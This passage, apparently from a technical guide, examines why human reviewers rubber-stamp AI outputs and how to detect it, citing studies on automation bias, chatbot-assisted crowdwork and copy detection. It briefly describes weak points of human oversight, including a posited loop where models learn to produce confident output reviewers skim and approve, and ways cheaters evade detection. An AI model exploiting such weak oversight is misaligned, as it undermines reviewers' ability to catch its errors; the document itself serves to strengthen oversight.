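Reviewers who have adjusted to a reliable model may not notice when it becomes less reliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system, which they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited its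 recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before answering. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The researchers expected that answering first would help people reject wrong recommendations.

Across both groups, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants would have done better in the first block by following every recommendation. By the last block every recommendation was wrong, and participants still accepted 42% of them.

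Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first ended up 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap could be due to chance.

The accuracy of participants' first answers did not change significantly as the system got worse, so the damage came when they revised those answers. They nevertheless became less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

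This is a reason for a labelling team to save the first answers as well as the final ones. In the running example, the blind reviewer disagrees with the 90% accurate model on 22% of replies. If the model's accuracy fell to 60%, disagreement would rise to 43%, and the team could see the change even if the reviewer noticed nothing. For the reviewer who copies nine labels in ten, disagreement would rise only from 2.2% to 4.3%.

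Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. This result is more worrying because the decline was much steeper than most real ones would be. But physicians in a clinic would know more about the patient than a recording reveals. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so the wrong recommendations may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy there.

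### Paid work and borrowed judgement

Some paid annotators ask a chatbot for the judgement instead of making it themselves. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of language model use in online work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of online workers used language models to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted to using them to answer open-ended questions.

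Velutharambath and colleagues then surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. This is a count of researchers rather than workers, and the researchers probably missed some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

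All of these figures concern written text. Workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot to choose between A and B, since that takes less effort than writing a paragraph. But chatbot use would also be harder to detect, because a one-letter answer has no writing style. An AI-like style was one of the researchers' most common clues, along with unusually fast completion.

Blind review doesn't stop workers from relying on a model. A worker who can't see the first model's label can still paste the item into another model, whose errors are likely to overlap with those of the first. The dataset then records the second model's label as an independent human judgement.

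The practice has also reached companies that train leading models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who lost work on OpenAI projects because they had used AI to do it. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, said it forbids the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Internal instructions tell the people who check contractors' work not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The article relies on internal documents and a handful of anonymous contractors, so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

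Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation that reported similar problems in Scale AI's work for Google. The programme was supposed to employ experts, but according to internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. A former manager said nobody verified that contributors had the degrees clients asked for, and there weren't enough people to track down the spammers. Supervisors were advised to look for chatbot text with ZeroGPT, the kind of detection tool that the OpenAI project's instructions prohibit. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before data reached customers.

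Working conditions make careless work more likely. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The union campaigns for these workers, and its survey did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how many errors these conditions cause. Still, a worker with too little time or training can approve a label much faster than they can justify changing it.

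### Too little time, context or skill

Time pressure also affects people outside paid annotation. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes seemed low, or when the system had already done well several times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

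The researchers then gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so most were not rubber-stamping. But often they only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised what it meant. A log of their activity would therefore have made the oversight look much better than it was.

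Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than the rest.

Participants could also recover from lapses, at least for a while. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that gain. A visible failure may have had a much shorter effect. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

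Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that missing context also weakens oversight. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can follow, so the person who has to approve a step may not understand how the agent reached it. Reviewers of model labels can face the same problem on a smaller scale. If they see a summary and its score but not the source document, they can judge how well the summary reads but can't check its accuracy.

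Reviewers may also lack the power to act on what they know. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a proposal that clinicians overseeing medical AI should have the authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical way to intervene, as well as time and knowledge of the system. In a labelling project, a reviewer who must justify every rejection in writing, but no approvals, has a reason to approve doubtful labels.

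Mitchell and colleagues' most far-reaching claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let a system do the work get less practice at it, which makes them less able to judge that work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other studies, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it doesn't measure how quickly reviewers of model labels lose skill. The experiments described above were too short to test that, and in Schlicker and colleagues' trial, people's unaided accuracy did not significantly decline. Long-term skill loss is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people miss errors within a single session.

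Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor approvals could make later review harder. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, and developers train the next model on those approvals, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that people can skim and accept. They present this feedback loop as possible, not observed. To test it, researchers could train one model on rested reviewers' approvals and another on tired reviewers' approvals, then compare how often fresh reviewers catch each model's errors.

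## How can rubber-stamping be detected?

A team can detect rubber-stamping by building tests into the review, or by looking for signs of copying in labels it has already collected. Built-in tests give stronger evidence, because the team controls which labels reviewers see and can know which are wrong.

### Hiding some labels at random

The simplest test is a blind arm, a random subset of items on which reviewers don't see the model label. Because the same people judge both kinds of item, any large difference in how often they agree with the model comes from seeing its labels. Call the agreement rate *B* on blind items and *S* on items with the label shown. If reviewers copy a share *r* of the shown labels and judge the rest as they would blind, then

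*S* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*B*

and the copy rate is

*r* = (*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

In the running example, the reviewer agrees with the model on 78% of items when blind and 97.8% when the model's labels are visible. Disagreement therefore falls from 22% to 2.2%, a proportional reduction of 0.198 / 0.22 = 0.9, which matches the true copy rate. The team can calculate this without reference labels. With 500 items in each arm, the estimate would usually fall within about six percentage points of the truth.

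The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues had a randomly assigned control group, so the formula applies to it too. A majority of unaided workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes, while a majority of those who saw its suggestions chose 81% to 87%. The copy rate for the panels' verdicts on those themes was therefore 68% to 78%, although some of the suggestions may have been useful reminders. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to sway than their online workers, so a team should measure its own reviewers' copy rate.

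The trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* had a less careful design, which leaves the amount of copying uncertain. Its two annotators agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time when they could see its labels, and slightly less often when blind. If agreement fell from 75% to 70%, for example, the copy rate would be 0.05 / 0.30, or 17%. But with only 40 texts, chance could easily shift the two agreement rates by several points. The annotators also worked with visible labels first, and having seen how the model labels emotions could have raised their blind agreement and hidden some of the copying.

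Because the drop was small, the team kept the labels visible while the annotators checked another 160 texts. In the published scores, the annotators agreed with the model slightly more (0.82 and 0.80) than with each other (0.79). Mild copying could explain this, but so could the model's labels being less noisy than one person's judgement, since each combined three runs. Hiding the labels on a random half of the 160 texts would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

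### Telling copying from sensible deference

The copy rate counts every dispute that disappears, whether the reviewer didn't look at the item or looked and was sensibly persuaded by a label that is usually right. The table compares two reviewers who would make identical judgements if they worked blind. One copies a random 90% of the model's labels. The other judges every item, overrules the model only on the 2,200 disputes they are surest about, and is right on all of those.

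| | Copies at random | Gives way selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, blind | 78% | 78% |
| Agreement with the model, label shown | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Copy rate, all items | 90% | 90% |
| Copy rate where the model is right | 90% | 100% |
| Copy rate where the model is wrong | 90% | 74% |
| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 92.2% |

Both have the same overall copy rate and differ only when that rate is split by whether the model was right, so a team needs reference labels for a sample of items in each arm. Experimenters often make the same split. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, records how often people follow the advice when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) expresses the distinction as two kinds of loss. People lose accuracy by following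 a model too often or too seldom, and also by failing to tell its good advice from its bad advice, which the reviewer who copies at random does not try to do.

Even the split can't identify every case of sensible deference. The reviewer described earlier, who is 85% sure of every judgement and accepts all of a 90% accurate model's labels, would have a copy rate of 100% on both right and wrong labels.

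### Planting errors

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, much as the dangerous commands did in Anthropic's experiment. To estimate a catch rate near *c* to within a margin *d* at the usual 95% confidence level, a team needs about

1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *d*²

planted errors. For a catch rate near 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 60. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250.

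Separating extreme cases takes far fewer planted errors. The blind reviewer in the running example catches 85% of errors and the copying reviewer 8.5%. If each sees ten planted errors, and the team treats anyone who catches fewer than five as a copier, it will misjudge each of them less than once in 500 tries. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb from research on estimating quantities such as prices. The rule sets the number of test questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 3,600 items would get 60 test questions.

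The team also needs to measure how often reviewers reject labels it knows are correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

#### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran a test of this kind in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the LLM judge's output. In a second round, they saw the judge's score and reasoning for each aspect, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes.

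The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. Their catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for errors of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

Reviewers with a catch rate of 44% and a false overturn rate of 10% dispute wrong labels 4.4 times as often as correct ones. On a two-class task, overturning every label they disputed would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about 81% of the time.

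The experts revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Dong, Lin and Lee conclude that experts often recognised a bad score without revising their own. But an expert who kept their rating after seeing a planted error was usually right to do so, because they had already rated the item without seeing the AI score. By the paper's figures, only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted score and away from the right one. If the AI score had been the default, as it is in much shown-label review, making no change would have left the planted errors in the dataset.

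The revision figures call for some caution. Where the AI score was sound, the revisions apparently fell on only 19% of the items, which would mean that experts changed about nine in ten of their ratings on that 19%. The catch rate also probably overstates how well the experts would detect natural errors, because the researchers dropped 8 of their 34 planted errors, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Experts are likely to miss errors that require outside knowledge. For example, one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated it blind.

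#### Errors that are too easy or too familiar

A planted error tests careful judgement only if a careless reviewer might miss it, because a glance is enough to catch an absurd label. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) analysed data from a crowdsourcing platform and found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but hardly any better on easy ones.

Teams may choose easy test items because they need to be certain of the right answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using preference questions with highly certain answers. This makes sense when the results affect pay, because workers should not lose money over a debatable comparison. But such questions can fail to test whether workers catch subtle errors.

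Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted items. If the pool is small, the same items recur, and workers tell each other about them. Airports face a related problem with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. The added images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this could make the system less effective. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts could pass the test without getting better at finding weapons.

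Real mistakes by the model make better planted errors than invented ones. A team could collect errors that earlier blind reviewers found, confirm them, and present them to new reviewers in the normal format. These errors are about as subtle as the ones the review is meant to catch, though errors that nobody noticed may be subtler. Reporting the catch rate by difficulty, as Dong, Lin and Lee did by size of error, also makes it harder for a few obvious planted errors to inflate the result.

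Planting errors also changes how often reviewers see them. If 1% of labels are wrong and the team plants errors in another 5%, reviewers see six times as many errors. Because people find rare targets harder to detect, they may catch more errors during the test than after it. Airports insert threats partly for this reason, to keep screeners' detection up. Early errors might also have a small effect in the other direction by teaching reviewers to distrust the model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected AI-filled tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens did not affect how they treated the next seven. Ten screens are probably too few to show what happens over weeks of work.

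Planted errors can't expose a reviewer who gives the items to a chatbot. The chatbot would probably reject many of the wrong labels, so the reviewer would appear diligent.

### Showing the label after a first judgement

With delayed reveal, reviewers answer before they see the model's answer, and can then change their own. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person, saw an AI prediction with an explanation, and then decided again. The first answer is a blind judgement of the item, and any change shows the model's influence on that reviewer for that item.

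Only items where the reviewer's first answer differs from the model's label can show how much the reviewer relies on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these items into four outcomes, according to who was right at first and whether the reviewer then switched. In the running example, the reviewer is right in 8,500 of the 22,000 disputes and the model in 13,500. A reviewer who used the labels well would keep most of the 8,500 correct answers and change most of the 13,500 wrong ones. A reviewer who switched at random nine times out of ten would keep 850 correct answers and 1,350 wrong ones.

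Delayed reveal keeps a wrong AI label from affecting the reviewer's first answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants judged legal cases from testimonies. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who gave their verdict before seeing it were more accurate than people who saw it first. When the assessment was right, seeing it first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the second, which was larger and more sensitive, found no significant benefit. Delayed reveal protects the final answer less well, as the trial of heart-sound diagnosis showed.

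The language-learning company Duolingo uses delayed reveal for labels that describe the speaker of a short sentence, such as whether they are a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators see the model's output only after making an initial judgement, which avoids anchoring but still lets the team compare the two (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*). The model sometimes spotted examples that people had missed, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!" for the vegetarian label. When the annotators' original labels marked an attribute as present, they were usually right, but the annotators often found only about half of the cases. That figure exaggerates how much they missed overall, because the team oversampled sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed.

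The main drawback of delayed reveal is the time it takes, because reviewers must fully judge every item blind. Reviewers can also enter a placeholder and wait for the model's answer. In the running example, a reviewer who tossed a coin for the first answer would agree with the model on 50% of items, compared with 78% for an honest blind reviewer, so an agreement rate far below their colleagues' would be a warning sign. A reviewer who asked a chatbot for the first answer would be harder to detect.

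### Shared mistakes in existing labels

Often a team has a finished dataset and can't repeat the review. The best evidence of rubber-stamping is then the mistakes that the reviewer shares with the model. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) used this idea to detect websites that copy from each other. A question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so two accurate sources working independently will often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one.

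Their later paper, *Data Fusion* (2015), gives the formulas for sources of different accuracy. Let the model's accuracy be *a*₁ and the reviewer's *a*₂, with *n* equally likely wrong answers. If the reviewer works independently, the probabilities are

both right: *a*₁*a*₂

same wrong answer: (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / *n*

If the reviewer copies a share *r* of the labels, they become

both right: *r* *a*₁ + (1 − *r*)*a*₁*a*₂

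same wrong answer: *r*(1 − *a*₁) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / *n*

The table applies these to a 90% accurate model and an 85% accurate reviewer on a five-class task, where each item has four wrong answers.

| | Independent reviewer | Copies 90% of labels | How many times likelier from the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 76.5% | 88.7% | 1.16 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.375% | 9.04% | 24 |
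| Different answers | 23.1% | 2.3% | 0.1 |

Multiplying the ratios for all the items gives the total strength of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the model on 19 of 20 items, an agreement rate of 95%. The record is only 1.6 times more likely to come from the copier if all 19 shared answers are right, but about 710 times more likely if two of them are wrong.

This calculation requires some idea of which answers are right. If reference labels are missing, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava alternate between estimating the right answers and estimating who copied, and give copied answers less weight in each round. In their introductory example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A majority vote gets three employers wrong, but their method eventually gets all five right. The method needs enough independent sources to outweigh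 the copiers. If every reviewer copies the same model, the method will count the model's mistakes as correct, as the Dawid-Skene method did.

#### When honest reviewers look like copiers

A shared wrong answer is weaker evidence of copying when it is an easy mistake to make. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) illustrates its method with ten sources that list the capitals of US states. Two of them give Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey, which adds 3.89 to the evidence for copying (on a logarithmic scale). A right answer shared by two accurate sources adds only 0.01. But a shared answer of New York City as the capital of New York adds 3.86, almost as much as Atlantic City, even though many people could make that mistake without copying anyone. The score is this high because the calculation assumes 50 equally likely wrong answers.

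An honest reviewer can also look like a copier. The blind reviewer described earlier misses half of the model's errors because the reviewer and the model find the same items hard. If the reviewer also chooses the model's wrong answer on 60% of those misses, the two will share about three wrong answers in 100 items, whereas a reviewer whose errors were independent of the model's would share fewer than one. The standard formulas would then make it about 95 times likelier that the reviewer had copied 30% of the labels than that they had worked independently, even though they never saw a label.

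Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava partly correct for this by replacing 1/*n* with the actual chance that two wrong sources choose the same wrong answer. A team could estimate that chance from the mistakes of blind reviewers. In the example, the correction would cut the odds from 95 to about 9. The rest of the false evidence comes from items that are hard for both the model and the reviewer, which the correction doesn't address. Comparing reviewers who see the labels with reviewers who don't is safer. If blind reviewers share three wrong answers per hundred items with the model and the others share nine, the six extra shared errors need explaining.

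Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of copying when there are fewer possible wrong answers. With two classes, such as a choice between replies A and B, two wrong answers to the same item always match. A shared error is then only about six times as likely from a reviewer who copies as from one who judges independently, so preference data needs more reference labels to reach the same confidence.

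### Looking for information the model doesn't have

When reviewers secretly copy labels from a chatbot, the team doesn't have the chatbot's labels and often has no reference labels either. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. Peer prediction scores workers by how well their answers match those of other workers, without using the right answers. Ordinary versions reward copying, since people who copy the same model match each other very well. The paper's method instead measures how much workers still agree after accounting for the model's answers.

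Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The team asks a language model to answer the questions, and groups together all the questions to which it gave the same answer.
2. For each question a worker answered, the team picks another worker who answered it too, and adds a point if the two agree.
3. It then picks a second question from the same group that the other worker answered. It takes away a point if the first worker's answer to the original question matches the other worker's answer to this second one.
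4. It averages the results within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

(With more than two possible answers, "agreement" covers any pair of answers that occurs on the same question more often than chance would predict.)

Every question in a group has the same model answer, so two workers who copy the model agree just as often on different questions as on the same one, and their points cancel out. Two honest workers agree more often on the same question than on different ones, because both are responding to something in the question that the model's answer doesn't capture.

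In the running example, the team already has the exact labels that reviewers saw. The table shows the expected scores for two kinds of pair.

| | Ordinary peer prediction | Conditioned on the model label |
|---|---|---|
| Two blind reviewers | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Two reviewers who copy 90% of labels | 0.458 | 0.001 |

The copying pair has a higher ordinary score than the honest pair. Conditioning the score on the model label reverses the order and brings the copying pair's score close to zero.

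#### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The stronger one covers any form of cheating, but it requires the team's model labels to account for nearly everything in the cheaters' labels. This means that a cheater's chatbot should add almost no information about the right answer beyond what the team's labels provide, and two cheaters' chatbots should share almost no errors that the team's labels don't account for.

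The weaker guarantee covers what the paper calls naive cheating, in which a worker judges some questions honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. It requires only that honest workers' answers share more information with each other, beyond what is in the model's answers, than chatbots' answers share with honest workers' answers or with each other.

Zhang and colleagues checked these assumptions on 3,459 social media comments labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. Five language models each answered the questions three times. The stronger assumptions generally failed, even when the team and the cheaters used the same model, because separate runs of a model shared errors that a third run did not account for. The weaker assumption generally held when the team used the same model as the cheaters, but not reliably when it used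 a different one.

#### Tests with simulated cheaters

The researchers then replaced some workers in each dataset with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% reported GPT-4's answers, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how well four methods separated cheaters from the original workers. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

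| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid-Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Conditioned peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning made little difference on the comments but a large one on the preferences, which matter most for training reward models. It also made the results steadier. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or less, which means it ranked cheaters above honest workers. The corresponding figure for the conditioned version was 0.77. The conditioned version usually needed model answers for only about half of the questions to beat the ordinary one.

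These results depend on favourable conditions. The team and the simulated cheaters both used GPT-4, and the cheaters copied every answer, which makes them easier to spot than people who copy only some answers. But the original workers may have included real cheaters, so the scores could understate how well the method works. A score of 0.85 is too low to justify firing anyone, since some honest workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder items.

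#### Cheating that escapes

Several kinds of cheating can defeat the method. For example, a worker might judge an item, consult a chatbot, and answer "yes" if either answer is yes. Zhang and colleagues prove that blending answers this way can score higher than answering honestly when the chatbots share errors that the team's labels miss. They think people trying to save effort are unlikely to do this, which seems fair because the worker still has to judge every item.

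A more practical problem is that a worker may use a model the team hasn't thought of. The team can calculate the score with several candidate models and keep the lowest result, but it can't include every model. Shortcuts that don't involve a chatbot may also go undetected. If two workers always choose the longer reply without reading either, their answers will match more often on the same question than on different ones, and the method will reward them unless the model's answers depend on length just as closely.

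The method also needs at least two people to label each item, and many thinly overseen pipelines pay for only one. It can also fail on careful reviewers, who will score close to zero if a model's answers already reflect everything they know about a task, because their agreement then adds no information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is meant for subjective tasks or tasks where human experts are still the standard. The models they tested, the strongest of which was GPT-4, are now several generations old. Better models will leave fewer tasks where human experts are the standard.

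### Time, edits and approvals

Most labelling tools already record how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they edit or approve labels. These records are easy to check, but a suspicious pattern in any of them can have an innocent explanation.

Review times are most useful for detecting rubber-stamping when they are very short. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs over a minute to read two 150-word replies, so a reviewer who approves such comparisons every five seconds can't be reading them. Longer times show much less about the quality of a review. Workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment spent more time on each excerpt when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, but still moved towards those suggestions. In the study of debt cases, law students with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those without one. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum time per item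 by leaving the page open.

A low edit rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the labels are good, and a high one may consist of trivial changes. The edit rate can also depend on the reviewer's opinion of AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while the more sceptical half were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey, and they performed much like those who favoured AI. A team that screened reviewers with a questionnaire could therefore select a more careful group than it normally hires and underestimate how many errors its usual reviewers miss.

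Approval rates alone are not very informative, but they become more so if the team assigns items to reviewers at random. Each reviewer then receives about the same share of wrong labels, so large differences in approval rates must come from the reviewers themselves. In the running example, the blind reviewer would dispute about 110 of 500 randomly assigned labels and the copying reviewer about 11. This gap doesn't prove that the blind reviewer is judging well, since someone who rejected labels at random could dispute just as many. There would also be no gap if every reviewer copied. But a team with only a few good planted errors could give them first to the reviewer who disputed 11 labels.

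## How many human checks are needed, and what can they correct?

A team can estimate how many model labels are wrong by having people check a random sample. The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If about 10% of labels are wrong, roughly 860 random checks will usually put the estimate within two percentage points of the truth, whether the dataset holds 50,000 labels or 50 million. That figure assumes reviewers catch every error in the sample, which they rarely did in the experiments described earlier.

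### What a clean audit shows

If reviewers check 300 random labels and find no errors, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. This is because, if a share *e* of all labels is wrong, the probability that *n* random labels are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for problems.

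In label review, reviewers with a catch rate of *c* notice an error in only a share *e* × *c* of the items they check, so the upper bound becomes 3/(*nc*). The table shows this bound for catch rates from earlier sections.

| Catch rate | Upper bound after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 85% (blind reviewer in the running example) | 1.2% | 350 |
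| 44% (teachers shown planted errors in video ratings) | 2.3% | 680 |
| 13.6% (testers approving dangerous commands) | 7.4% | 2,200 |
| 8.5% (copying reviewer in the running example) | 12% | 3,500 |

The copying reviewer could audit a bad dataset and find no errors. In the running example, 10% of the model's labels are wrong, so a random sample of 300 labels contains about 30 errors, and the copying reviewer has an 8% chance of catching none of them.

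### Estimating what two reviewers missed

If two people check the same sample, the overlap between their lists of errors gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the errors, the total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 errors, which leaves 18 unfound.

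This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed it in 1896 to estimate fish numbers, and Lincoln developed it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 12 errors in common, the total could plausibly range from the low 40s to the mid-70s.

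Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the sample contains 100 errors, and 40 of them are too subtle for either reviewer to notice. If the reviewers independently find 50% and 40% of the other 60, they again find 30 and 24 errors, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 18 unfound errors, but the true number is 58, because the 40 subtle errors don't affect the counts.

If copying is truly random, the problem is instead that the reviewers find too few of the same errors. Two reviewers who each copy a random 90% of labels miss different errors, so the estimate would be right on average. But each would find only two or three of the 30 errors in a 300-item sample, usually with none in common, and the formula needs shared errors to produce a usable estimate. Real copying is probably worse, because both reviewers are likely to accept the same plausible mistakes.

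The same limit affects larger comparisons. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by language models, about which papers belonged in a literature review. All nine sets included 84 of the 316 papers confirmed as relevant, while seven papers appeared in only one set, always one made by people. But the researchers confirmed relevance only for papers that at least one of four original workflows had put forward, so the study could not count relevant papers that all four had missed.

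### Checking only the doubtful labels

Teams often save money by having people check only the labels that the model is unsure about. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many remain. Suppose that in the running example the model is unsure of 20,000 labels, of which 5,000 are wrong, and confident of 80,000, of which another 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers who check only the unsure labels can fix at most half of the errors, and their results would be the same whether the confident labels contained 50 errors or 15,000.

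Medical researchers call this verification bias, or partial verification bias (Arifin and Yusof, 2025, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*). Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a suspicious test result, so a study that counts only patients who had biopsies will misjudge the test. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. For each test result, researchers use the share of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it (*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*).

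The correction can be large. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages as harmful. Reviewers check every flagged message and find that 800 are harmful. They also check 90 of the 9,000 unflagged messages and find 3 harmful ones. Among the checked messages, the model caught 800 of 803 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 99.6%. But if 3 in 90 unflagged messages are harmful, the model missed about 300 harmful messages, and its sensitivity is 800/1,100, or 73%. Because this estimate depends on three messages, the true figure could be from about 50% to 93%.

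*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* notes that Begg and Greenes's method assumes the choice of whom to verify does not depend on who has the disease, once the test result and other recorded information are taken into account. Reviewers would break this assumption if they opened the unflagged messages that looked suspicious. The rate of 3 in 90 would then be too high for the unflagged messages they didn't open.

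#### Known sampling probabilities

A team can avoid the assumption by randomly choosing which labels to check, using probabilities it sets. It can still check doubtful labels more often, as long as every label has some chance of being chosen. It then weights each error it finds by one divided by that label's probability of being chosen.

In the example with 100,000 labels, the team might check 500 of the unsure labels (one in 40) and 400 of the confident ones (one in 200). It would expect to find 125 errors among the first and 25 among the second. The raw error rate in the sample is 150/900, or 16.7%. Weighting gives

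125 × 40 + 25 × 200 = 10,000 errors

which is the correct 10% of the dataset.

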